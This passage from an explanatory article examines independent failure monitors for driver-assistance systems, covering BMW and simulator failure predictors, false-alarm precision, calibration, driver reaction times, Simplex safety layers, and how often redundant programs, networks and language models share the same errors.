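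The monitor seems to have worked partly by learning that slow driving is risky. The cars drove more slowly on average before disengagements, and the monitor tended to miss failures at high speed and flag normal driving at low speed. It may partly have been detecting busy streets. An earlier version, in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020), also used the number of objects the car had detected, which could help distinguish busy streets from quiet ones.

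Another monitor uses the planned path. Every tenth of a second, the BMW's software plans where the car will be over the next three seconds. These plans often change before a failure. In one of Kuhn's examples, the software kept planning a lane change with sharper and sharper turns while the car stayed in its lane, until the safety driver took over. His measure of how much a path bends averaged about 25 degrees in ordinary driving and more than 45 degrees in the four seconds before a disengagement. This monitor reached an AUROC of 0.87. It was better than the motion monitor more than three seconds before a disengagement, and slightly worse in the last three seconds, once the trouble had begun to affect how the car moved.

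Kuhn also trained a monitor on camera images, combined all three, and built his own versions of two earlier methods for comparison.

| Monitor | AUROC for BMW disengagements |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a second steering system | 0.58 |
| Ensemble of steering networks | 0.64 |
| Car's motion | 0.85 |
| Planned path | 0.87 |
| Camera images | 0.92 |
| Motion, planned path and camera combined | 0.96 |

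The comparison with a second steering system did much worse here than in the MIT test, but under much harder conditions. Kuhn trained the second system on far less data than MIT had. The BMW recordings also include city intersections, where a steering network without a route cannot predict which way the car is about to turn, while the MIT researchers designed their system for highways. The ensemble was also at a disadvantage because it measured the uncertainty of substitute networks, not of BMW's software. Neither method learned from failures, while Kuhn's monitors trained on about 2,000 of them. The table therefore mostly shows the value of having a record of the same system's failures.

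An outsider may find records of past disengagements harder to get than live data. A separate camera can film the road, and the car's internal network provides speed and steering, but the planned path normally stays inside the carmaker's software. In *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2021) say they used BMW's recordings because there was no public data on autonomous vehicle disengagements. A carmaker, by contrast, collects new examples on every test drive. According to TUM's press release about the project, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, central storage lets each car's monitor learn from the whole fleet.

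### Creating failures in a simulator

A simulator can produce failures much faster than test drives can, and without danger. Cheng and colleagues use one to find mistakes made by their monitor, EvoEye, and train it on them. The primary system is Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, running in the CARLA simulator. Apollo has separate modules that detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. EvoEye uses a quarter of a second of messages from these modules to estimate the risk of a collision in the next three seconds.

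Cheng and colleagues first trained the monitor on six hours of random simulated driving in each of two situations. In one, other vehicles cut in and brake on a highway. In the other, the car crosses an intersection while other vehicles turn and cross in front of it. The monitor then improved itself in rounds:

1. For each simulated drive, EvoEye calculates the average gap between the risk it predicted and what happened. If it gave a risk of 0.1 one second before a crash, the error for that frame is 0.9.
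2. It picks an earlier drive at random and checks the errors on similar drives. If they are large or vary a lot, it usually simulates a small variation, such as a car cutting in slightly sooner. Otherwise, it is more likely to choose a new drive from the full range of possibilities.
3. After 20 new drives, it retrains on everything collected so far and recalculates all the errors.

EvoEye searches a simulator for drives that the monitor gets wrong, including safe drives that the monitor flags as dangerous. The usual search looks for crashes, but the monitor may already predict many of them.

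Cheng and colleagues set the warning threshold to flag about 5% of safe frames. Before self-training, the monitor flagged 48.9% of the frames shortly before a collision on the highway, compared with 11.1% for the best rival. At the intersection, it flagged 64.8%, compared with 35.0%. Self-training raised the monitor's share to 56.4% on the highway and 75.0% at the intersection. Most of the improvement over the best rival therefore came from the monitor's design and the signals it uses.

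The monitor improved at the intersection partly by warning more often. Judging from the published precision and recall, the share of safe frames it flagged there rose from just under 5% to about 6%, while on the highway it stayed at about 7%. But the AUROC also rose in both situations, so the monitor got better at distinguishing dangerous frames from safe ones. Choosing the drives carefully also mattered. Six more hours of random driving raised recall at the intersection to 69.5% but reduced it on the highway to 42.6%.

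The researchers trained and tested the monitor in the same two situations, with one driving system and simulated traffic, so it could do much worse on real roads. It also needs messages that most carmakers do not share, though the researchers could read them because Apollo is open source. Most of the useful information seems to have been in the list of detected objects. Using only that list, the version without self-training had an AUROC of 0.719 on the highway and 0.905 at the intersection, compared with 0.774 and 0.918 using messages from all four modules.

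### Do internal signals add anything?

Advani and colleagues tested whether a monitor works better with access to the inside of the primary system. They used two research networks: LaneSegNet, which draws a map of nearby lanes from seven cameras, and VAD, which uses camera images to plan a path for the next three seconds. A network turns an image into an output through many intermediate calculations, whose results might show that a scene is difficult even when the output looks normal.

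For each network, the researchers trained one monitor on these internal numbers, one on information available without them, and one on both. The third is essential because an internal monitor can predict failures well and still be of no use if the outputs already contain the same information. Adding the internal numbers to a good output monitor shows whether they improve it.

For lane maps, a failure meant an average error of more than half a meter in the position of the lanes. The output monitor received 167 numbers describing the predicted map, such as the network's confidence, the curvature of the lanes and how consistent their width was. It reached an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.780 for the internal monitor. This may work because a bad map often has visible flaws. At the worn merge, for example, the map might show a lane that suddenly doubles in width.

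For planning, a failure was a planned path that averaged more than 2 meters from the human driver's path. The monitor without internal access received 24 numbers: the driving command (such as turn left), nine measurements of the car's state and six points on the planned path. Its AUROC was 0.924, compared with 0.868 for a monitor that received 512 internal numbers.

Adding the internal numbers did not clearly help in either case. For lane maps, the AUROC fell by 0.0135, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.035 to a rise of 0.008. That interval includes zero, so the true effect could be slightly good or slightly bad. Combining the two monitors' final scores raised the AUROC by 0.007, again within the margin of error. If a car had rejected the riskiest fifth of the lane maps, the combined score would have reduced the failure rate among the rest from 32.86% to 32.78%, a difference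 no driver would notice.

The result depends on how much information the output monitor receives. In a version of the planning test that also counted collisions, an output monitor given the car's motion and the driving command had an AUROC of 0.753, and one given the planned path and the command had an AUROC of 0.815. Both did worse than the internal monitor, at 0.844, but an output monitor given all three kinds of information reached 0.900. Comparing the internal monitor with only one of the weaker versions would have suggested that internal access was valuable.

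### Is the comparison circular?

One objection to the planning result is that the test defines failure by the distance between the planned path and the human's path, and the output monitor receives the planned path as input. It could learn, for instance, that VAD's longer paths tend to end up farther from the human's, which would give it an advantage that has little to do with danger.

Advani and colleagues accept that this makes a high score unsurprising, so they repeated the test with other definitions of failure. Two of these depend on information that the output monitor does not receive. One counts planned paths that come within a meter of another road user, whose position the monitor is not given. The other counts planned paths that touch the road edge when the human's path did not, and the monitor has no map.

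| Definition of failure | Internal numbers only | Outputs, motion and command | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m from the human's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| More than 2 m from the human's path, or a collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| More than 1 m to the side after 3 seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading off by more than 10 degrees | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
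| Within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not given |
| Touches the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

This answers most of the objection. For the edge of the road, the output monitor, which had no internal access, still did better. For other road users, the two monitors tied and neither was very good, so some of the output monitor's lead under the other definitions may well be circular. But if internal access were important, it should have helped most where the output monitor lacked the relevant facts, and it did not. The researchers deliberately used simple monitors, and a more complex one might get more out of the internal numbers.

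The heading test shows another way a score can mislead. A monitor given only the driving command scored 0.795, because heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. Among sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. Drivers already know that turns are harder than straight roads, so they need a monitor that can identify which turn the car is about to get wrong. Kuhn's motion monitor may have a similar problem with slow traffic.

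The tests are also limited because they used recorded drives, so VAD never controlled a car. The recording follows the human driver's path whatever VAD plans, so a small error cannot grow and other drivers cannot react to it. If a plan touches the edge of the road, the test cannot show whether VAD would have corrected it half a second later or crashed. The lane-map test scores only predicted lanes that roughly match real ones. It therefore ignores lanes that the network missed or invented, which could be some of its most dangerous errors.

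### What an outsider can get

This audit used some outputs that a carmaker would normally keep private, including the planned path and the network's confidence in each lane. It therefore does not show that an outsider can match a built-in monitor without the carmaker's help. But it suggests that a carmaker could support an independent monitor by sharing the lane map and the planned path as the car drives, without revealing how its networks work.

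A monitor without access to the primary system's internals can still use the car's motion and a separate camera. Kuhn combined the two on the BMW recordings and reached an AUROC of 0.95, but only after training on disengagements that BMW had supplied.

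## How often would a warning be right, and would it come in time?

Even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95, like the one in the BMW test, may give mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Nobody seems to have measured the precision of an independent monitor's warnings in everyday driving, so most of the figures here are calculated from offline tests and simulations. The evidence on drivers' reaction times comes from experiments with takeover requests, not with supervisors.

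### From recall to precision

Precision depends on the recall (r), the share of ordinary moments that the monitor flags (the false alarm rate, f), and the share of driving time that belongs to a failure (p).

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The top line is the time that the monitor flags correctly, and the bottom line is all the time that it flags.

The MIT test by Fridman and colleagues included 6,500 six-second disengagement periods in 420 hours of driving, or about 2.6% of the time. An average hour contained about 93 seconds of disengagement periods and 3,507 seconds of other driving. The supervisor's 9.6% error rate came from a sample with equal amounts of each. If that rate applies separately to disengagement periods and to other driving, the supervisor would flag 84 seconds an hour correctly and 337 wrongly, so about 20% of the flagged time would be correct.

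Most of those disengagements were probably routine, and real failures are rarer. If the primary system failed once in 100 hours, the same supervisor would correctly flag about 5.4 of the six seconds that matter and wrongly flag about 34,600 others. The driver would still see nearly six minutes of warnings an hour, almost as many as before, but only about one in 6,400 flagged seconds would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 9.6% to about 0.0015%.

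The rate of one failure in 100 hours is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that both error rates are 9.6%, but the published figure is their average. If the supervisor missed 4% of the disengagement windows and wrongly flagged 15.2% of the others, precision at the MIT rate would be 14%. If it missed 15.2% and wrongly flagged 4%, precision would be 36%.

A single alert can also cover several flagged seconds. If each false alert lasted ten seconds on average, the 337 wrongly flagged seconds would merge into about 34 false alerts an hour. There would be at most 15 correct alerts, one for each disengagement, so up to about 30% of alerts would be right. The driver would still get an alert every minute or so.

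In simulator tests of EvoEye by Cheng and colleagues, warnings were also right less often where danger was rarer. On the highway, 3.8% of the test frames came within three seconds of a collision, compared with 15.3% at the intersection. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe frames, and before self-training, 21.7% of the frames the monitor flagged on the highway were that close to a collision, compared with 71.1% at the intersection. Part of the gap arose because the monitor was better at the intersection, but if danger had been as rare there as on the highway, the intersection figure would have been only about 35%. Both situations were also far more dangerous than real traffic, since a third of the highway test drives and three-quarters of the intersection ones ended in a collision.

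### Choosing a threshold

Cheng and colleagues tried a stricter and a looser threshold. For each, they counted a drive as flagged after either one risky frame or three in a row. The counts below are calculated from their published precision and recall for 75 highway drives, which averaged about 22 seconds.

| Target share of safe frames flagged | Risky frames needed | Collision drives flagged (of 25) | Safe drives flagged (of 50) |
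|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 25 | 42 |
| 5% | 3 in a row | 25 | 39 |
| 1% | 1 | 21 | 30 |
| 1% | 3 in a row | 16 | 19 |

A monitor with a low false alarm rate per frame can still give a false alarm on most drives. *ReAP* (2026), a paper on failure monitors for robots, points out that a threshold set separately for each moment does not limit false alarms over a whole run. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of seconds at random, a minute of safe driving would pass without a false alarm only 55% of the time, and an hour almost never would.

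A threshold set on one group of drives can also miss its target on another. Cheng and colleagues set theirs on a separate group of drives that included only 25 on the highway. On the test drives, the actual rate was about 7% for the 5% target and about 1.9% for the 1% target.

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a failure than to give an unnecessary warning. If missing a failure is 1,000 times as bad, the monitor should warn whenever the chance of failure is above about 0.1%, even though nearly all the warnings near that threshold will be false. A well-chosen threshold can therefore result in low precision. But this calculation treats all false alarms as equally bad, and they probably do more harm if drivers start to ignore the warnings.

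Fridman and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest average of the two error rates. At the MIT rate of disengagements, this choice treats a missed second as 38 times as bad as a wrongly flagged one, because there are 38 times as many ordinary seconds. With one failure in 100 hours, the ratio would be 60,000.

Another approach is to fix how often the driver has to help. Hecker and colleagues did this by handing the riskiest 10% of scenes to a human, so their monitor only had to rank scenes correctly by risk.

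### What a "5% chance of error" requires

A monitor that shows drivers a percentage has to do more than rank scenes correctly. It also has to be calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. AUROC does not test this. Halving every score would make a calibrated monitor uncalibrated without changing its AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

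Training often distorts a monitor's probabilities. Kuhn trained his BMW monitors on equal numbers of disengagements and ordinary sequences, which makes failures look as common as normal driving. A monitor trained this way might put the chance of failure at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If failures take up 2.6% of real driving, the true chance is about 19%. If there is one six-second failure in 100 hours of driving, it is about 0.015%. Engineers can correct the monitor's estimate if they know how common failures are on the road, but that is hard to find out.

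Besides calibration, a monitor needs what Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) call sharpness in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. For a driver, this would mean that the displayed chance of failure rises well above the average at a bad merge and falls well below it on a clear road. The paper points out that a forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day of the year can be perfectly calibrated. Similarly, a car monitor that always showed the average failure rate would be calibrated but useless.

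Researchers usually test calibration by sorting predicted probabilities into bins and comparing each bin's average with how often the event happened in that bin. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the expected calibration error. Several 2025 and 2026 papers report this error for driving or for camera-controlled machines, but none tested a supervisor on a production car.

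The most informative study is *CoSel* (2026), which tested a collision predictor on 22 routes in two simulated towns. In each frame, the study projected 15 possible paths at constant speed and compared the predicted risk with how often a path touched another road user. The average calibration error was only 0.07 to 0.08, but the predictor overestimated mid-range risks and underestimated the lowest ones. When the car used its own detections plus those from roadside sensors, paths with a predicted risk of 75% touched another road user 57% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 35% did so 24% of the time. Wrongly predicting zero risk is the worse mistake for a driver. With only the car's own detections, 7.1% of paths with a predicted risk of zero touched another road user. Roadside sensors reduced that to 2.9%, and adding other vehicles' shared plans reduced it to 2.4%.

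Recalibration can often improve raw scores. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) predicted whether camera-controlled systems, including a racing car, would stay safe, and found that uncorrected predictions tended to be overconfident. Recalibration reduced the error even for predictions far ahead. One of the best methods was isotonic regression, which replaces each score with how often the predicted outcome occurred at similar scores and never reverses the scores' order. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) found errors below 10% in its uncorrected lane-change predictions, and recalibration reduced those errors too.

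These results don't carry over well to rare failures. An average error of seven percentage points is larger than the 5% the driver would see. The usual test also groups predictions too coarsely. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026), for example, uses 15 bins of equal width, so every prediction below 6.7% falls in the same bin, whether it is 5% or 0.01%. A monitor that always showed 0% would score almost perfectly if failures were rare enough.

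To show that a displayed 5% risk is accurate, developers first have to define the error and the period, such as leaving the lane within the next five seconds. They then need many separate occasions when the monitor gave a figure near 5%, and repeated readings at the same merge do not count as separate. About 1,800 occasions, with about 90 followed by a failure, would be enough to place the true figure between about 4% and 6%. If the system fails once per 100 hours, collecting 90 failures would take at least 9,000 hours of driving, and longer if some failures happened at other readings. Every other reading needs its own evidence. When drivers take over early, developers cannot see whether the system would have failed, so some of the data would have to come from simulation.

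Low readings take a lot of data to check because failures at those readings should be rare. To be 95% confident that a reading of 0.1% is not too optimistic, developers would need about 3,000 separate occasions without a failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses the harder problem of proving that a whole vehicle's crash rate is low. Its method combines road tests with what engineers can already justify, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and otherwise makes the most pessimistic assumptions that fit. A monitor's developers could use the same approach. But Zhao and colleagues warn that a major software update or a move to another country may change the failure rate, so earlier evidence would only partly apply. They also argue against basing safety claims on a falling trend in disengagements.

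Even good calibration can fail in unfamiliar scenes. Valentin and colleagues work on software that locates an aircraft from images of the runway. They warn that such software can be confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data, so they add a separate check. The software estimates the positions of the runway's corners in the image, uses them to calculate where the aircraft is, and then calculates where the corners should appear from that location. If the two sets of corner positions differ by too much, given the stated uncertainty, the software rejects the result. This works because a runway has a known shape. The check would be harder to apply to a merge with worn lane markings, though a detailed map might serve the same purpose.

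### Two seconds of warning, four seconds to react

Hecker and colleagues' predictor covered the next two seconds, so a correct warning could come anywhere from two seconds before a failure to the moment it began. EvoEye did better in simulation, flagging all 25 highway collisions with a median lead time of 4.2 seconds and 98 of 99 intersection collisions with a median of 2.8 seconds. A simple rule based on the time until two vehicles would collide caught all 99 intersection collisions, but with a lead time of only 1.1 seconds.

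The 4.2 seconds may make EvoEye look better than it is. Cheng and colleagues trained it to recognize collisions less than three seconds away, so at least half of its highway warnings began on frames that they counted as safe in their own test. Some of these warnings were presumably responses to early signs of real trouble, in which case the precision figures are too low. Others may have been false alarms in drives that happened to end in a crash. The researchers chose three seconds partly because of earlier work on collision avoidance systems and seatbelts that tighten before a crash, both of which act without waiting for a distracted driver to respond.

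In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues measured how long drivers take to resume control. Twenty drivers used a Level 3 system in a moving simulator while answering trivia questions on a tablet. The car issued takeover requests before problems such as a work zone, a slow vehicle or missing lane lines, usually five or ten seconds ahead. Drivers took control after an average of 4.13 seconds. A driver who took that long would have been too late to do anything about more than half of the intersection collisions that EvoEye predicted.

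The researchers estimated that after taking control, drivers needed another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal driving, judging by their steering and how much they looked at the road ahead. Part of this delay may come from how gaze was measured. The gaze figure covered a running 17-second window, so if that window was the preceding 17 seconds, a driver who looked at the road immediately and never looked away would still need about 12 seconds to reach the study's 70% mark. But steering also varied more during the first 30 seconds. The drivers may have been able to make one quick correction but been less ready for a second problem just after it.

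Schwarz and colleagues cite other experiments with similar results. In one, drivers took around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to stabilize the car. In another, drivers could take over within a couple of seconds whether they had five or seven seconds of warning, but with five they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. On a test track, drivers responded to urgent alerts in a little over two seconds. A Level 2 driver who is already watching the road should be among the faster to respond, but would then need about four more seconds of hard braking to stop from 65 mph, or less time to steer back into the lane.

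These experiments are all about ten years old, and today's drivers have more experience with automation. In the simulator, the takeover request always arrived, and drivers knew what it meant. But a supervisor's warning may be false, so drivers would have to decide whether anything is wrong.

Warning earlier does not fully solve the problem. The simulated car gave a mild notice 30 seconds before a planned highway exit, then two increasingly urgent ones at ten-second intervals. The largest group of drivers waited about 22 seconds, until just after the third notice. Earlier warnings also usually rest on weaker evidence, so drivers get more false alarms.

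### Should the monitor act instead?

If drivers react too slowly, the monitor could brake or hand control to a simpler system. Engineers call this a Simplex design. An advanced controller drives the car, and a decision module switches to a simple backup controller that engineers can verify when the car approaches an unsafe state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup only has to keep the car safe, so it does not have to drive as well as the advanced controller.

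*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to obstacles that the primary system has missed. Its safety layer uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a geometric method instead of a neural network. The safety layer brakes if it finds an obstacle that the primary system has missed and that the car could hit before stopping. In the paper's tests, the safety layer's own calculations took less than a twentieth of a second even in the worst case.

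Because the method is simple, the researchers could prove when it works. An obstacle of a given height is always detectable within a certain distance, and the car must be going slowly enough to stop in that distance. For an obstacle 0.75 meters high, the maximum speed for their simulated car was 17.71 meters per second, or about 40 mph. Below that speed, the car with a deliberately blinded primary system did as well as one that braked from the start, but there were more collisions at higher speeds.

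Forty mph is well below highway speed, and the Mountain View car was going about 65 mph when it left its lane. If the safety layer had detected an obstacle of that height only at the guaranteed distance, about 21 meters, hard braking would have cut the impact speed to about 51 mph. That could still reduce injuries, but it falls short of the promised collision avoidance. The proof also covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away.

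Unnecessary braking is the main argument against such monitors. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) placed a harmless obstacle in the next lane of a simulated road. The car finished all ten runs with the primary system alone, but only one with a safety layer called Perception Simplex, which kept making emergency stops. When the researchers gave the safety layer the primary system's lane lines, it could respond to obstacles in the next lane by easing off the accelerator instead of braking, and the car finished seven runs. When the primary system missed an obstacle in the car's own lane, it crashed in every run, while both versions of the safety layer stopped the car in time.

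The improvement relies on correct lane lines, which a car may not have at a merge with worn markings. If the primary system mistook the gore for its lane, the safety layer might treat a real danger as an object in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover cases where lane and obstacle detection both fail, and they show that the new version can be riskier than the old one in those cases.

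A monitor can also intervene often without preventing the failure that matters. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands that did not necessarily cause collisions, such as one to skip a required checkpoint. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. With another collision-focused method, which intervened about 50 times per run, the car completed 40%. With a monitor designed for these faults, it completed 73%, with about five interventions per run.

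Even when a backup controller can handle a fault, it is hard to choose when to switch to it, because it can recover only from certain states and engineers have to estimate which. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that a cautious estimate restricts the advanced controller more than necessary. The usual alternative, a filter that continually adjusts the advanced controller's commands, can make control jittery. Jäger and colleagues instead recalculate the safe region as conditions change and choose among several backups. This kept simpler path-following robots safe when the researchers introduced faults. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that a separate backup may not be independent, because it can share sensors, power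 or computers with the main system. Designers have to examine what is shared and show that the switch happens early enough for the backup to work.

Having the monitor act is easiest to justify when a collision is seconds away and the evidence is physical, such as a solid object in the car's path. A distracted driver cannot respond to a warning in a twentieth of a second. Only informing the driver makes most sense when the evidence is a disagreement or a risk score. The MIT supervisor would be wrong for 337 seconds of every hour. Those errors would be annoying as a dashboard light, but braking hard at each flag could cause a rear-end crash. The monitor may also be unable to determine which action is safest. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, their safety layer stops braking once the primary system has detected a deer, even if the car then hits it, because swerving might cause a worse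 crash.

A carmaker could have the monitor warn the driver at a low threshold and brake only at a much higher one. An outside company would find this harder because, although it can add a camera and a screen without the carmaker's help, it should not be able to take over the brakes.

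## When do both systems miss the same danger?

A supervisor that compares two systems gives no warning when both make the same mistake, such as following the same wrong line at the worn merge. These shared failures limit how much the supervisor can help even an attentive driver. Most of the evidence on them comes from image recognition, ordinary software and language models rather than cars, though one test used a driving simulator.

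If a person checks every disagreement, the errors that remain are:

remaining error = P(both give the same wrong answer) + P(they differ) × P(the person then gets it wrong)

A perfect checker reduces the second term to zero but cannot change the first, because nothing prompts the person to look.

A second system is appealing because both systems should rarely fail at once if their failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one does not change the odds that the other fails. If each system then fails at one merge in 100, both fail at only one in 10,000.

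### Testing independence on the MIT photographs

In the image test by Fridman and colleagues, ResNet-50 was wrong on 25.2% of the photographs and VGG-16 on 29.0%. If these errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on 7.3% of the photographs (0.252 × 0.290), but they agreed on a wrong label for 10.7%.

That comparison understates the dependence because the 7.3% includes every image that both networks get wrong, while the 10.7% leaves out images that they got wrong in different ways. The rest follows from the two error rates and the 23.3% of images on which the networks disagreed.

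| Outcome | Actual share of images | Share if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66.0% | 53.1% |
| Only ResNet wrong | 5.0% | 17.9% |
| Only VGG wrong | 8.8% | 21.7% |
| Both wrong | 20.2% | 7.3% |

The two networks were wrong on the same photograph almost three times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. VGG was wrong on 80% of the photographs that ResNet got wrong. Mistaken or ambiguous official labels may explain some of this overlap, but probably not most of it.

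Disagreement still caught more than half of ResNet's errors, mainly because the networks had 1,000 labels to choose from. On 9.5% of the images, both networks were wrong but chose different labels, so the arbitrator flagged them. These images make up about two-thirds of the ResNet errors it caught. A car at the worn merge may have only two lines to follow, so it has far fewer ways to be wrong. If every shared error had produced the same answer, disagreement would have caught only about 20% of ResNet's errors.

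### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams each write their own version of a program, and a computer compares the results, usually by majority vote. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. The MIT design is similar, but it relies on a driver instead of a backup procedure.

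*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The researchers then ran every program on one million random test cases.

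Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

The overlap varied widely between pairs. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed all of them too. Another Virginia program failed 53 tests, only two of which any Irvine program also failed. The second Virginia program would have been a much better supervisor for the Irvine programs, although nobody could have predicted that from its author's university.

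Shared misunderstandings explain some of the overlap. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Several missed one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The researchers suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

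The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students objected that the student programmers had worked too casually and tested too little. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, citing their own experiment, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had counted identical faults in the code instead of tests on which programs failed together. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The two researchers cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, written by a method close to the critics' own, whose results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently.

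The evidence favors Knight and Leveson in the argument about independence, although one of their critics, Michael Lyu, later co-wrote *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, which still calls the correlation of faults "a debatable topic". A second system can be useful despite their result, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. Voting among three of their programs reduced the average failure rate about 18-fold, from 0.0007 to 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced it several hundredfold.

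*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Many programs made the same geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using different coding agents helped only a little. Among pairs of imperfect programs from different agents, 55% failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 65% for pairs from the same agent.

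Majority voting among groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which the researchers consider a practical success. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting did little about the shared geometry mistake, and a supervisor that watches for disagreement would also have trouble catching a mistake that both systems make.

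### How much do neural networks' errors overlap?

A supervisor for a car is more likely to be a neural network than a hand-written program. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured the correlation (ρ) between the errors of small image-recognition networks. A correlation of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 means that the networks fail on exactly the same images. If both have the same low error rate p, then:

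P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

If two systems each fail with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the second system also fails in about ρ + p of the cases where the primary system fails. This fraction never falls below ρ, however reliable both systems become. Suppose each system fails once in 10,000 scenes. If their errors were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million scenes. A correlation of 0.01 raises that to about once in a million, and 0.6 raises it to about once in 17,000. For the two MIT image networks, the correlation works out to about 0.65.

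Gottschalk and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between networks' errors. Training the networks on separate images reduced the correlation most, from 0.71 to 0.58 for handwritten letters and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for small photographs, but it also made the networks less accurate. Changing the design or the random starting point made almost no difference. They could train networks to make uncorrelated errors, but only by making the networks worse at the task.

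The networks' confidence was little help in finding shared errors. Their failures coincided almost perfectly among the images on which the two were most confident, while the correlation fell to about 0.25 among those on which they were least confident. The confident group contains few errors, and some may be labeling mistakes, but the pattern suggests that a monitor that looks for doubt in either network could miss errors they share.

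These networks were small and used simple images, and the two designs differed by a single layer. Detectors for driving can differ much more. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compared several on 2,000 images per camera from the CARLA driving simulator. It counted both missed objects and false detections as errors, then measured how often every version was wrong about the same object. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, is the share of objects on which some versions were right and others wrong.

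| Set-up | All versions wrong | Versions differ |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 19.4% | none |
| Same detector, two cameras | 15.5% | 8% |
| Same detector, five cameras | 9.7% | 22% |
| Two different detectors, one camera | 9.6% | 18% |
| Five different detectors, one camera | 4.4% | 33% |

A second camera 30 centimeters from the first removed only a fifth of the errors, while a different detector on the same image removed half. If two equally good detectors made errors independently, both would be wrong on only about 4% of objects. Using two different detectors would also mean settling disagreements over 18% of the objects, far too many for a driver.

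The choice of which detectors to pair also matters. The researchers conclude that detectors with different designs share fewer errors, and in the best of their 21 pairs, FCOS and SSD, both detectors were wrong on only 7.1% of objects. But the worst pair, SSD and YOLOv5n, also combined two different designs, and both were wrong on 15.8%. A carmaker or supervisor company would have to measure the overlap in errors, since knowing the designs isn't a reliable way to predict it.

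Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. A model used to grade others tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

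Disagreement between models can be informative even when a majority vote doesn't help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A supervisor only has to notice that a model disagrees, not determine which answer is right, though with 15 models, at least one might disagree on nearly every question.

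### What two systems in the same car share

A camera-based supervisor and a camera-based primary system face the same low sun, fog and worn paint. If their makers trained them on similar recordings, both may also lack examples of the same rare objects, such as an overturned truck. The MIT supervisor was linked even more closely to Autopilot, because it learned from Autopilot's steering.

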